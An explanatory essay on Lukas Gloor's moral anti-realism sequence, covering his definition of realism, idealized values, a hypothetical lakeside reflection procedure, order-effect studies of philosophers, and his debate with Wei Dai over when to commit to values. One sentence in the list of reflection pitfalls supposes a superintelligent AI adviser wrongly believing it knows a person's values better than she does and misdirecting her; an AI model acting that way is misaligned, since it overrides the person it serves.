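# Lukas Gloor on moral reflection and when to settle one's values

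## Gloor's question and the terms he uses

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are about and whether anything makes them true. It matters in practice when a person is unsure what is right and must choose between thinking further and settling on a view to act on. How long it makes sense to keep thinking depends partly on whether there is an answer to find.

Lukas Gloor, a writer on ethics originally from Switzerland, took up this problem in a nine-post sequence on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Gloor had earlier written *The case for suffering-focused ethics* (2016) for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research charity that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale. In the sequence he argues that moral anti-realism is probably correct and builds a framework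 for reasoning about morality if it is. He also wanted to give people a shared basis for discussing ethics and metaethics, and to point out what anti-realism implies for effective altruism.

The Center's listing, *Sequence on moral anti-realism*, dates the first five posts to 2020. The sixth, *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, appeared on 25 January 2022, and the eighth, *The Life-Goals Framework*, on 3 February. The ninth, *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, contains the account of reflection that the earlier posts lead up to. It was out by 2 April 2022, when Gloor published *Moral Anti-Realism*, a summary of the whole sequence.

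### Realism, narrowly defined

Gloor uses "moral realism" to mean the view that a moral reality exists independently of what any speaker thinks or wants, and that this reality settles even contested questions. His usual example is population ethics, the study of how to value bringing new people into existence.

Many philosophers require less of moral realism than Gloor does. On Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's definition, a moral realist need only hold that moral claims are literally true or false and that some of them are true. Peter Railton calls himself a realist because his theory ties moral goodness to what fully informed people would want from an impartial standpoint, and he considers it an advantage that utilitarians and Kantians could both accept the outline. Gloor thinks this leaves too much open. He agrees that some moral statements, such as "Torturing innocent children is wrong", are practically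 self-evident, and he calls this view "minimalist moral realism". He does not call it simply "realism" because it gives no guidance where careful people disagree. Gloor states at the outset that he does not claim to refute every position that academics call realism.

Two positions meet his standard. Non-naturalists believe in moral facts that no non-moral vocabulary can express. Gloor calls this idea irreducible normativity and considers it confused. Naturalist realists identify moral facts with ordinary features of the world. Gloor interprets any form of naturalism strong enough to matter as the prediction that philosophically sophisticated people would converge on the same answers if they reflected under ideal conditions. He finds this prediction intelligible but thinks it is false.

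Moral anti-realism denies that there is such a reality. Gloor sums up his own version in the slogan "Morality is 'real' but under-defined". An idea like "doing good impartially" has enough content to rule out many moral views as mistaken but not enough to single out one, so several remain defensible. He therefore rejects the label "nihilism" and the suggestion that for an anti-realist anything goes.

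### Can a confident realist be morally uncertain?

Gloor defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about what, all things considered, we morally ought to do, a definition he takes from a 2020 book by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. For a realist, this means having an unclear view of the moral reality. Gloor asks what makes us confident that this reality exists if it is unclear to us. He concludes that anyone who is morally uncertain should either be unsure about realism as well or be a confident anti-realist. He allows one exception, which he calls trivial, for a person who trusts an expert who vouches for realism without telling them what morality requires.

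Gloor considers three responses. A realist could point to the self-evident cases as proof that moral facts exist, and add that other moral facts may never be knowable. Gloor answers that a fact nobody could learn even in theory would be irrelevant in practice. He also doubts that the idea is coherent, because we can't classify an unknown fact as moral without already having some grasp of what would make it true.

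A more modest realist could be sure of the self-evident part of morality and unsure only how far morality extends beyond it. Gloor grants this, but this position is again minimalist realism. Confidence that torture is wrong is no evidence that population ethics has a correct answer.

Gloor doubts the third and most tempting way out, which is that we can know moral philosophy has a subject matter before we understand it. Someone who sees a large grey animal behind the bushes can be certain that an animal is there without knowing whether it is an elephant, a hippo or a rhino, and early students of chemistry and mathematics were supposedly in the same position. Gloor thinks this gives the early students too much credit. A cave-dweller who thought of "counting and things related to it" had not thereby settled whether fractions, imaginary numbers or geometry belonged to the subject, because the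 thought was too vague to refer to anything definite. Chemistry and mathematics later acquired accepted methods for deciding what counts as knowledge in the field, but moral philosophy has none. He suggests that there may be nothing more to its subject than the blurred contours. Convergence among reasoners under ideal conditions could persuade him otherwise.

The argument met a direct challenge in July 2025. In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Marcus A. Davis (2025), who heads the research organization Rethink Priorities, holds that the philosophical evidence for choosing between causes such as global health and animal welfare is too weak for high confidence. He imagines ten rival accounts of how life began, still in dispute after decades, and says that a non-biologist should put a probability of not much more than 0.1 on the correct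 one. Gloor brought up his own argument in the comments, adding that nobody had pushed back on it in three years.

Davis objected, again using the origin of life as an example. There is a fact about how life on Earth began, and a fact about what caused the Big Bang. Both may be totally inaccessible to us now, yet nobody infers that they have nothing to do with biology or physics, and we know enough to rule out many possible answers. Davis asked why moral facts should be different.

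Gloor replied that these facts are out of reach only for us. We can imagine observers who learn them, such as aliens running experiments on Earth 3.8 billion years ago or cosmologists elsewhere in a multiverse watching new universes form. With irreducibly normative facts, however well placed and powerful we imagine the observers to be, we can still ask whether their moral beliefs are correct, and nothing in the scenario would settle the question.

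Gloor's point about inaccessible facts works against moral facts that no observer could check. It is less effective against a naturalist who thinks the moral facts are discoverable but not yet discovered. For the naturalist, the comparison with the origin of life holds, because there is an answer that we lack and a better-placed inquirer could find. But we still need a reason to be so sure that there is an answer. We know that life has an origin because organisms exist and once did not. Nothing comparable shows that there is a correct population ethics, and Gloor's point about missing methods matters more here than his point about inaccessible facts.

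Davis's second complaint was that the dispute might be largely over the word "realism". If realism has to cover the contentious questions, he argued, uncertainty about those questions naturally threatens it, but he was content with the minimalist kind. Gloor agreed that he had made a semantic choice, and defended it because the realists he meets in effective altruism do expect a correct theory that covers population ethics. His argument therefore applies to people who hold that ambitious view while admitting they do not know what the theory is, and does not apply to realists in Sayre-McCord's sense.

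### Three ideas in place of "moral uncertainty"

If there may be no one true morality, a morally uncertain person has to say what they are uncertain about. An example is someone who cannot decide whether it is good to create additional happy people. Gloor's ninth post offers three more precise ideas to replace the broad idea of moral uncertainty.

A person may expect that with plenty of time and information she would reach a firm view, and so give that view more authority than her present hunches. Gloor calls this deferring to moral reflection. How much she defers depends on how far she expects reflection to change her current guess.

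Reflection might also fail to settle the matter. She might finish still undecided, or reach quite different values depending on small details of how the reflection went. Her values are then under-defined, meaning that all the facts about her beliefs and psychology do not determine a unique set of values as hers. This too is a matter of degree. Some people knowingly accept the possibility, while others run into it unexpectedly because they never considered it.

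Finally, she may be unsure whether moral realism is true, which is metaethical uncertainty. Some people in this position act as though realism were true, even if they doubt it, because they feel their actions would matter less otherwise. Gloor calls this wagering on moral realism.

One person can be in all three conditions at once, and may find it hard to tell whether they haven't yet found an answer or there is none to find. In a forum discussion titled *Why should we care whether or not moral realism is true?*, Gloor admits that separating uncertain values from under-defined ones "can get tricky".

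### What an anti-realist can get wrong

Deferring to reflection only makes sense if a person's current values can be mistaken. Gloor thinks they can be, even without a moral reality, because they can differ from the person's idealized values, meaning what they would value if they were "perfectly wise and informed". When he looks back at the moral questions on which he changed his mind, he seems to have followed arguments and stable intuitions toward something he now regards as an improvement, rather than drifting at random. Factual errors can also lead a person's values astray. Someone who builds a theory of well-being on a crude picture of human motivation might abandon the whole framework after learning some neuroscience.

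Idealized values are also attractive to anyone undecided about metaethics. If there is a moral reality, a wiser and better-informed self is the most likely to detect it, and if there is none, that self's values are still of personal interest.

The phrase "perfectly wise and informed" is vague until someone describes how a person would become so. Gloor therefore introduces the reflection procedure, a hypothetical process for reaching idealized values. It has two parts. The reflection environment is the tools, company and options available to the person. The reflection strategy is how the person uses them.

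Gloor calls his worked example of an environment "My favorite thinking environment". It is a comfortable place, something like a Google campus or a mansion by a lake in the forest. The person there has a well-meaning, superintelligent AI adviser that knows the various schools of philosophy and gives advice as neutrally as it can. Gloor notes that full neutrality may be impossible, since nobody can do philosophy without some method, and the adviser must already have one.

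The adviser also helps run virtual reality experiments on simulated copies of the person, including copies of their younger self. One experiment tests whether the person would hold the same values if they had read the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer after the rationalist blog LessWrong instead of before it. In another, a copy first meets effective altruists in San Francisco rather than Oxford. Gloor picked these cases because they are common routes into the movement, and because he sees people's ethical views cluster by place and early reading. Other copies might live as someone of a different gender, ethnicity or class, to expose biases, or receive enhanced minds and feel kinds of emotion new to them. The person can also talk with simulated historical figures and study what other people concluded from their own reflection.

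When an experiment is over, the copies write up what they learned. If a copy has an insight it can't put into words, the person may let that copy make the final decision. Whoever makes the final decision gives the AI a precise written specification of values, which could be a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, or take some other form. This specification then counts as the person's idealized values.

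The design leaves nearly every choice to the person reflecting. Gloor contrasts it with an environment that leaves the person almost no choices, where the AI writes a tree of yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to assign a type of values, much as a personality quiz does. He would not want to use this environment himself, because he would understand too little to control the result, but he concedes that its designers could make it reliably safe from fanatical or accidental outcomes.

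### Strategies, convictions and life goals

Suppose someone enters the lakeside mansion certain that relieving suffering comes first. She asks the adviser what relieves it best and declines any experiment that might weaken that commitment. Gloor would call her strategy conservative, because it guards existing views. Another visitor arrives with no settled view and runs every reading-order test on offer. Gloor would call his strategy open-minded, because it aims to learn as much as possible and privileges no view yet. These strategies are ends of a spectrum, and most people fall somewhere between them, often firm on some questions and undecided on others. Even the open-minded visitor must eventually become more conservative in order to write the document.

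The conservative visitor guards a conviction, Gloor's term for an opinion that a person protects against unwanted change. When a commenter on the ninth post compared forming convictions to hard-coding a belief, Gloor answered that he meant little more than being very confident of not changing one's mind, and that people with convictions do sometimes change them. Convictions differ from other confident opinions in how much it would matter to the person if they changed. Gloor is confident he will never like beetroot, but he would not much mind if he joined a community that thought beetroot was cool and peer pressure led him to like it. He would consider it far more of a tragedy if the same thing happened to his moral convictions.

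Convictions matter this much because they are linked to life goals. A life goal is an aim that a person adopts as part of their identity and organizes their life around. Gloor's eighth post gives a stricter definition, in which the person wants the objective for its own sake and has successfully taken up an "optimizing mindset" toward it. This means they try to keep the goal from drifting, pursue it in every part of life, and look for better ways to achieve it. He includes "successfully" because people deceive themselves about what they are pursuing. A doctor who cares a great deal about saving lives on the ward, but never considers whether a different career or a donation would save more, has what Gloor calls a life plan rather than a life goal. Changing a life plan feels like ordinary personal development, whereas people who have dropped a life goal tend to describe their past self as somebody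 else.

Life goals need not concern morality, though many people adopt some form of doing good as theirs. A person can also have a life goal without yet knowing its objective. Deferring to moral reflection can itself be a life goal, of the type Gloor calls indirectly specified, in which the person commits to a procedure for finding the objective. This still commits them to a way of reasoning that treats values as something to be discovered, and Gloor warns that small differences in how the reflection begins could change its outcome.

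## Does moral reflection have a single right endpoint?

Suppose two copies of the same person enter the lakeside mansion, one having read Peter Singer first and the other LessWrong, and they hand in different documents. A moral realist would say that at least one of them has made a mistake, while an anti-realist has to decide whether there was anything to be mistaken about.

### Discovered or created

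The realist's best evidence is the history of moral attitudes. They have changed enormously, we regard most of the changes as progress, and intelligent, otherwise decent people often failed to notice moral catastrophes around them. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor grants this and expects further insights under better thinking conditions. But he finds the progress less impressive given that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham favored equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalization of homosexual acts in the late eighteenth century. A realist could reply that Bentham supports their view, since one careful reasoner reaching conclusions early that many others reached later is roughly what we would expect if there were moral truths to find. However, realism in Gloor's sense also requires agreement to form on questions such as population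 ethics, where it has not.

Gloor compares the moral options to a landscape partly hidden by fog, in which each mountain is a complete and coherent moral framework. If the fog lifted to reveal a single unmistakable mountain, moral realism would be true. Gloor thinks there are several mountains, but he allows that what look like separate hills could be the outskirts of one massive mountain we have failed to recognize.

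An anti-realist can deny that everyone's moral reflection would lead to the same values and still think that people can discover their own. On this view, a person's idealized values are "here for us to discover" because there is already a fact about what she would conclude if she reflected with an open mind. This requires her reflection to have a single endpoint, so that she would not reach vastly different conclusions on different runs of the same reflection or end up indifferent across a whole range of options.

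The view fits some familiar cases of error. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) describes a woman who feels passionately about a cause but would drop it if she realized she was trying to impress a friend, and a man who is inclined to buy a grand piano but would give the $10,000 to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. It is natural to say that both already had an answer but had not found it.

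Other anti-realists hold that we have to create our values. Someone who cares about both fairness and total happiness can know every consequence of her options and still have to decide which matters more. On this view, open-minded reflection is too passive, because she can keep collecting considerations forever. To finish, she has to bring her own convictions and make a moral outlook part of who she is.

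Gloor thinks moral reflection is partly discovery and partly creation, and that people underrate how much we create. Much of what a person learns about the moral options works like discovery. But since several views are defensible, personal factors decide which one appeals to her, and those factors can differ if she runs through the reflection again.

Gloor returned to his slogan "morality is real but under-defined" in late 2025, in the comments on a LessWrong post titled *Reminder*. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who argues that people should be less certain about metaethics, had asked whether Gloor was a full anti-realist. The word "real" separates Gloor from anti-realists who think nobody ever makes a philosophical mistake, not even a 14-year-old who adopts Ayn Rand's philosophy after reading one book. He would accept moral facts if there were some way to identify them, for example if intelligent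 evolved minds would be receptive to discovering them. He would not require the facts to motivate everyone who understood them.

Gloor compares under-defined morality with athletic fitness. Marathon runners and 100-meter sprinters train toward different bodies, and both count as fit, though someone who never exercises does not. A marathon runner who knows this has no reason to give up the marathon. However, runners and sprinters can train side by side, while people with different views on population ethics want the same future to go differently. Gloor acknowledges this tension and replies that having a preferred view gives nobody the right to "play dirty" against others.

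### Where people's interests stop giving guidance

Population ethics is Gloor's main example of a question that our moral ideas leave open. He thinks of ethics as being about others' interests. Preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, seems to him a pretty good guide for a wise and all-powerful guardian of a fixed population. The guardian would have to weigh conflicting wishes, but everyone whose wishes count already exists.

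Now suppose the guardian can also create people. A hundred people live on an island, and the guardian could add fifty more, all of whom would be happy. The guardian can satisfy the newcomers' interests if they are created, and if they aren't, they never exist and no one's interests go unmet. Everyone gets what they want either way, so aiming for that doesn't help the guardian decide how many people there should be.

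It doesn't settle who they should be either. Gloor points out that some possible happy people would be very grateful to exist, while others would be happy but would think it fine if they had never been born. The guardian can't settle this by asking what the newcomers would want, because the answer depends on whom the guardian creates.

A realist can reply that preference utilitarianism is merely incomplete and that a better principle would cover both cases. The search for one has run into impossibility theorems, which prove that no theory of population ethics can meet certain sets of conditions that each look compelling. Gloor doesn't rest his case on these theorems, because he suspects that they often contain hidden assumptions and exclude other ways of posing the question. But his own approach eventually runs into the same dilemmas. He finds that people have strong and opposite intuitions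 about basic matters, such as whether non-existence is a problem, and he can't see where any of them is going wrong. This disagreement is good evidence that present arguments don't settle population ethics, but weaker evidence that ideal reflection wouldn't, especially if the question could be posed better.

### Choices with no neutral option

If several views are defensible, the conditions under which a person reflects may determine which one she adopts. Gloor lists features of these conditions that she has to choose without a neutral option.

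She needs to decide, for instance, whether to have company. Years alone could make her lonely and bored, which might affect what she ends up valuing. If she brings other people in, she may start arguing to impress them, or sympathy may lead her to adopt the values of people she loves.

She also has to decide whether to alter her own mind, and whether she would still trust the judgment of the person she became. Carlsmith considers an extreme case. Having all the relevant information would require a mind far beyond any human's, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world of tiny mirror-like machines with light ricocheting between them. Galaxy Joe doesn't think it is conscious, and can't explain its appeal except to say that it's "kind of like happiness". Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy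 Joe tells him that would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith knows that he would agree if he went through the same changes, but that doesn't show whether the changes would be improvements.

The order in which a person meets arguments could affect where her reflection ends. Philosophers often aim for reflective equilibrium, in which a person's general principles fit her judgments about particular cases. Gloor suggests a model in which her attachment to her principles grows each time she reaches such an equilibrium based on what she knows so far. An argument that would have shaped her principles in the first week would therefore have to overturn established ones if she first met it in the tenth year.

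Her adviser could warn her about this, but the adviser has to choose words and an order to present things in. Friends and expert philosophers frame things in their own ways too. Gloor adds that having no competition or urgent causes could change what she comes to value.

### Order and framing among professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether philosophical training protects people from effects of this kind. They presented moral scenarios in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia. In one pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man into its path. Among philosophers, 54% of those who saw Switch first rated the two actions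 as morally equivalent, compared with 73% of those who saw Push first. The shift was similar among people outside academia, from 53% to 68%.

The order also affected which principles the philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of the double effect, it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reported that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, compared with 46% if they had seen Push first. Endorsement was 70% when the orders of two pairs of scenarios both encouraged people to treat the cases in each pair differently, and 28% when both encouraged people to treat them alike. For respondents with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

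The researchers gave philosophers a better chance to resist the order effect in a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of them to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The median response time on the first boxcar case rose from 49 to 98 seconds, but the order effect was no smaller. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch as equivalent when Switch came first, and 45% when it came second. Philosophers, including those who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem, were about as susceptible as everyone else.

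Wording had a larger effect. In one scenario, a disease was expected to kill 800 people, and participants chose between a program that would save 200 for certain and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Other participants read the same options worded as how many would die. In this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about lives saved, and 79% when they read about deaths. Philosophers who already knew about framing effects were no less affected.

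The effect of scenario order on philosophers' principles did not replicate. In the second study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, no detectable difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the changed mix of scenarios may be responsible. This result matters more for Gloor's purposes than the others, because a person who reflects for years would carry her principles forward, while her reaction to a boxcar scenario would probably fade.

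Experiments that take minutes can't reveal much about years of reflection. A visitor to Gloor's mansion could consider the cases in both orders, compare notes with her copies and return to the cases a month later, and the chance influences on any one session might cancel out. They might instead compound if, as in Gloor's model, each early verdict becomes a principle that shapes the next. We can't tell from the experiments which would happen, but they do cast doubt on the idea that training, or knowing about a bias, is enough to remove it.

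### Errors that a person could avoid

Gloor separately lists pitfalls that are avoidable in theory but perhaps not in practice. The strange environment could cause a breakdown, or tempt a person to lock in some values just to finish. Her copies might refuse to take part in the experiments. Attackers could simulate her reflection to try to influence the result. She might set out to study pleasure and end up spending centuries in pleasure simulations. A search for persuasive arguments could turn up some that work by exploiting quirks of the human mind. Gloor imagines a candy so delicious that people would give up all their other values for more of it, and would feel as if they had been converted to a candy-centered morality. An AI adviser could also mistakenly believe that it knows her values better than she does, and misdirect her.

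Good security would help against attackers, and a time limit would help against addiction. Unfairly persuasive arguments are harder to screen out, because the designer needs a standard of fairness. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call this brainwashing, but after reading the book she would call it a more compelling vision of life. One possible test is whether the same method could have persuaded her of anything, as a hypnotic pattern of pixels might. But attachment to a home town or family would also fail this test, since people grow attached to whichever ones they have, and the novel might pass it, since it may work only because of its content. Screening out unfair persuasion therefore itself requires a judgment call.

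Gloor is unsure how much weight to give avoidable errors. He thinks we can't simply imagine ourselves as people who never make them. If we distrust our present moral views because we are fallible, we also have reason not to expect too much from reflection.

### Carlsmith on choosing a procedure

The difficulty of telling insight from brainwashing is part of Carlsmith's wider argument about what he calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of her would value it. Gloor treats this view as equivalent to his own idea of deferring to moral reflection.

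The view would be easy to apply to a robot whose software explicitly stored the goal of maximizing paperclips. We could make the robot smarter and check that the goal stayed the same, but we wouldn't need to idealize the robot at all, because we could read the goal directly from its software. Human values are tangled and not stored in this explicit form, and the procedure is meant to make them definite. We can't require the procedure to preserve a person's true values when its output defines them.

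We might look for a procedure that is best for anyone, such as supplying all the relevant facts. This would correct simple mistakes, such as when a man wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot without feelings. But knowing the facts doesn't determine how a person should resolve a conflict between two things she values for their own sake. Requiring empathy or a calm mood as well would already favor some values over others.

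The person's present attitudes may not settle which procedure to use, because she may be as torn about procedures as about everything else. She could also reasonably turn against a procedure on learning that it would make her lose something she cherishes. Letting her idealized self choose is circular, since which idealized self she has depends on the procedure. The resulting self's endorsement of the procedure isn't enough either, because someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips could endorse the brainwashing.

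Adding more checks doesn't end the search either. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years make a good authority, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years would seem to make a better one.

Carlsmith concedes that this might not matter if very different procedures lead to similar conclusions. Even without full convergence, there could be enough agreement to rule some things out. For example, none of his plausible idealized selves would want to torture cats, so it would be a mistake for him to devote his resources to it. But he gives up the hope of a single authoritative standard. He concludes that a person can't forever try to approximate the self she would become, and has to "actively create" herself, often in the here and now.

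Gloor quotes and adopts this conclusion. He thinks that more time, more information and enhanced copies would not change what it feels like to ask oneself what to value, and that the worry about reasoning in the wrong way might never go away. A person who puts off creating herself until she is inside the procedure already makes herself into someone who trusts the procedure more than her own moral intuitions.

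Carlsmith goes further than Gloor needs to, saying that a person could reject their idealized self even if every procedure led to the same one. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self. For Gloor, reliable convergence would show that there was something to discover.

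### When under-defined values are a problem

If reflection clears up a person's confusion but no answer stands out, she understands the options, but choosing one feels arbitrary. She may decide to give several moral frameworks a share of influence, like parties in a parliament. She will at least know that her values are under-defined. Someone who would reach different answers in different runs of reflection may never find out, because reaching any one of them feels the same as discovering her true values. She would have to compare several runs to notice.

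Gloor does not think either outcome is bad in itself. A more detailed view would often make no difference to what a person works on. Some people are content to be indifferent where experts disagree, and don't insist that their preferences satisfy every axiom of rational choice. Others care mainly about finding the correct moral theory if there is one, and accept that their reflection may yield nothing definite if there isn't.

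Under-defined values become a problem when a person would have reflected differently if she had noticed what she was assuming. Gloor's example is someone who believes in moral realism and so avoids forming convictions where her peers disagree. If she learned that realism is probably false, and that her approach could leave her values under-defined, she would start relying more on her own intuitions. But if one of her deep principles is that she should not go beyond what experts agree on, she could learn all this and carry on as before.

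### Does dependence on the set-up rule out a best answer?

If different set-ups for moral reflection lead to different endpoints, that counts against a single right endpoint only if no set-up is better than the others. Similarly, when a thermometer in the sun and another in the shade give different readings, we conclude that at least one is badly placed, not that the air has no temperature.

A realist can say that one set-up for reflection is better than another if it is more likely to lead to the truth. We may not know which set-up that is, but our ignorance doesn't make them equal. Gloor remarks that if different runs of reflection produce different outcomes, the way we reflect is somehow unreliable, which is a natural thing to say if there is a correct answer. An anti-realist has no independent truth to appeal to, so Carlsmith's argument is most damaging to the view that each person's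 idealized values already exist for her to discover.

Anti-realists can still rank some set-ups. In the comments on *Reminder*, Gloor says that reflection does not necessarily have a single correct target, but that there are certainly bad ways to do it. Reflection that ends in addiction, or under an attacker's control, is worse by almost anyone's standards. Once we discard such cases, Gloor's view still requires several of the remaining set-ups to be equally good and to lead the same person to different values.

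Choices such as whether to reflect alone or with others make the first claim plausible. A person could try to avoid choosing by reflecting under many set-ups and combining the results, but she would then have to choose among many rules for combining them. The second claim is a prediction about years of reflection that nobody has undertaken, and it is supported mainly by brief experiments and current disagreement about population ethics. It is also more likely to be true of some people than of others. Someone with no settled view about creating happy people could easily reach different conclusions under different set-ups. Someone who would keep the same view on that question whatever she read first may well have a single endpoint, but that would be due to a conviction she already held when she began reflecting.

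## Keeping values open or committing early

A person's existing convictions can determine the conclusions she reaches through reflection, so it matters when she forms them. If moral realism were true, the obvious time to commit would be once she knew enough to recognize the correct answer. Gloor thinks there is no correct answer to wait for, and so no single right time for everyone to commit. Wei Dai thinks almost everyone should be less certain than they are, and sees little reason to commit now.

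### Dai's case for waiting

Dai first objected in a comment on *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He was confused about topics that seemed very important to ethics, such as the nature of consciousness, and asked how it could be right or safe to form moral convictions in that state. Technology might one day make him intelligent enough to think of many new moral arguments and better understand the existing ones, and he was reluctant to commit until that happened or he had almost no hope that it would. He also didn't see how he could commit even if he wanted to. A persuasive argument might change his mind the next day unless he somehow stopped himself from hearing it, which he thought could damage his whole system of beliefs.

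Dai pressed the point in late 2025, in the comments on *Reminder*. He argued that human brains are limited and that people have explored only a tiny fraction of the possible arguments. Future tools might let someone see what she would conclude if she thought for a hundred years under each of many sets of assumptions about reasoning, and compare the results before choosing a set. Dai asked whether Gloor would advise a person with an IQ of 100, or people living 1,000 years ago, to lock in their basic assumptions. If not, he asked, why shouldn't Gloor wait until his own IQ is 200, or for another 1,000 years?

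Dai's historical comparison supports waiting on some matters more than others. We would want a woman living 1,000 years ago to hold her theology loosely, but if she was convinced that torturing prisoners was wrong, we would not want her to suspend that conviction until philosophy improved. Yet her neighbor may have been just as convinced that heretics should burn, and neither could have told from the strength of their feelings which of them ought to wait. The comparison shows that sincere conviction is a poor guide. But since no one can wait 1,000 years, people need something to live by in the meantime, and the comparison doesn't provide it.

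### The commitments that reflection already requires

Gloor's main reply is that waiting involves commitments too. Before anyone can reflect in the lakeside mansion, she has to decide whether to bring company, whether to alter her mind and how far to trust the adviser. If she is qualified to make these decisions before reflecting, Gloor asks, why can't she form other convictions just as early? She may even be better placed to form those, since she has thought for years about how much she owes to strangers but has no experience of arranging virtual reality experiments on copies of herself. Gloor applies the same reasoning to Dai's example. If someone trusts a moral intuition more than she trusts her choice of how to reach an IQ of 200, deferring to her enhanced self's conclusions could be riskier than keeping the intuition.

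Gloor also doesn't think that a person preserves more options by refusing to fix anything. He argues in his eighth post that this would only leave her aims under-defined. In the exchange with Dai, he added that reasoning with no fixed assumptions never ends. At some point she has to decide, for example, whether it makes sense to speak of moral facts that can't be expressed in non-moral terms. Any moment for deciding seems arbitrary to him, so he considers it legitimate to trust his intuitions already.

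However, needing some commitments to begin reflecting does not show that moral commitments should come early. A scientist has to assume that her instruments work before she can measure anything, but this doesn't entitle her to assume the result. Reflecting with other people is a choice of method, and a person could make it provisionally and try reflecting alone later. Dai can also accept that she must commit eventually without concluding that she should commit now.

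Gloor therefore needs the further claim that people's moral intuitions are more reliable than their choices about how to reflect. Familiarity is only weak evidence for this. Trolley problems are among the most familiar cases in moral philosophy, yet Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases swayed even philosophers who said they had a stable opinion on them.

Gloor concedes in a footnote that human fallibility is a reason not to form convictions now, and equally a reason not to place too much hope in open-minded reflection. Further reflection at least offers chances to catch an early mistake, whereas a conviction is hard to correct. But reflection could also lead a person to abandon something she was right to believe.

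### Questions that some people can settle now

Gloor worries less than Dai about future persuasive arguments, because by a conviction he means a confident prediction, not a hard-coded belief. Someone who often had to abandon her convictions would be overconfident by her own standards. But someone with a conviction can stay open to changing her mind through a process she endorses, as long as she has good reason to think the change unlikely.

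Whether someone has good reason to defer depends on the question. Gloor agrees with Dai that they are both confused about consciousness, that the matter isn't urgent, and that they should defer. He also admits to a poor grasp of decision theory and of infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes containing infinite amounts of value.

Gloor considers the choice between altruism and self-interest the most straightforward to settle early. Everyone has to choose eventually, even if they choose a mixture, and few questions are more urgent. The difficulty has little to do with unfinished science or complicated philosophy. Arguments such as Peter Singer's on famine or Derek Parfit's on personal identity might still surprise someone, as might getting to know people with much harder lives. But they can look into all of this today, without a superintelligent adviser.

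Gloor also thinks some people can decide now how to reason about morality, including whether to reason as a realist would. He sees no safe default, because every method of further reflection already relies on some view of how to reason about morality.

Population ethics is his most controversial example. He doesn't expect any new consideration to bring all careful thinkers to the same view, because population ethics involves applying moral principles to cases they leave open. The convictions he has in mind are mostly about broad questions, such as whether preventing suffering takes priority over creating happiness, and needn't amount to a complete theory. He suspects that people usually get their views from a strong reaction to some simple thought experiment and add the theory later as "extra furnishing".

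Gloor's prediction that people will never all agree is plausible, but a person deciding when to commit to her values needs to predict whether her own views would change with more reflection. A new argument could change her mind even if it didn't persuade everyone else.

### What delay costs

Gloor's practical test is whether the clarity gained from more reflection is worth more than what one could achieve in the meantime by acting on a less certain view. For a donor who can't decide between helping farmed animals and preventing human extinction, a month of reading that might redirect her next thirty years of donations is clearly worthwhile. If she has already read for ten years and her views have stopped changing, an eleventh year is likely to add little. The result also depends on the person. Someone with a few convictions already knows roughly where her reflection is heading and can fill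 in the details, while someone unsure how to reason about morality at all may be unable to make progress until better tools are available.

Gloor told Dai that he would have had less energy for philosophy if he had expected to remain uncertain about most of it, and would have worked less hard if he hadn't known that his purpose was to reduce suffering. He doubts that he would have found nearly as many important considerations. He thinks keeping values open could also hold back a whole community. Its members could agree to work on whatever matters according to any plausible set of values, but they would probably overlook unpopular or distressing projects that only someone deeply committed to particular values would look for.

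Gloor acknowledges that this may just be how his own brain works, and Dai is a good counterexample. Uncertainty has evidently not kept Dai from finding important considerations, since Gloor's list of ways reflection can go wrong draws on Dai's comments.

Gloor also applied Dai's question to Dai himself, suggesting that a version of Dai with an IQ of 200 might see more considerations and still find them disorienting. In that case, waiting would have had a downside without settling anything. Gloor concedes that Dai's argument would persuade him about any area of philosophy that wasn't already clear to him. But several areas are already clear to him, and he finds it hard to imagine how they could become muddled again.

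In his eighth post, Gloor gives a reason to be wary of this sense of clarity. He describes deciding between skiing and a weekend at home. He pictures both options and reframes them until one feels right, so if he settles on skiing, he sees being cold and tired as a chance to train his resilience. He thinks people choose careers and life goals in much the same way, and he warns that reframing makes it easy to rationalize. A question may therefore feel clear to someone because she has already settled on an answer. This matters more for a claim such as "moral realism is false", which can be wrong however comfortable she is with it, than for a choice about what to live for, where being at ease with the choice is part of choosing well.

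### Good and bad reasons

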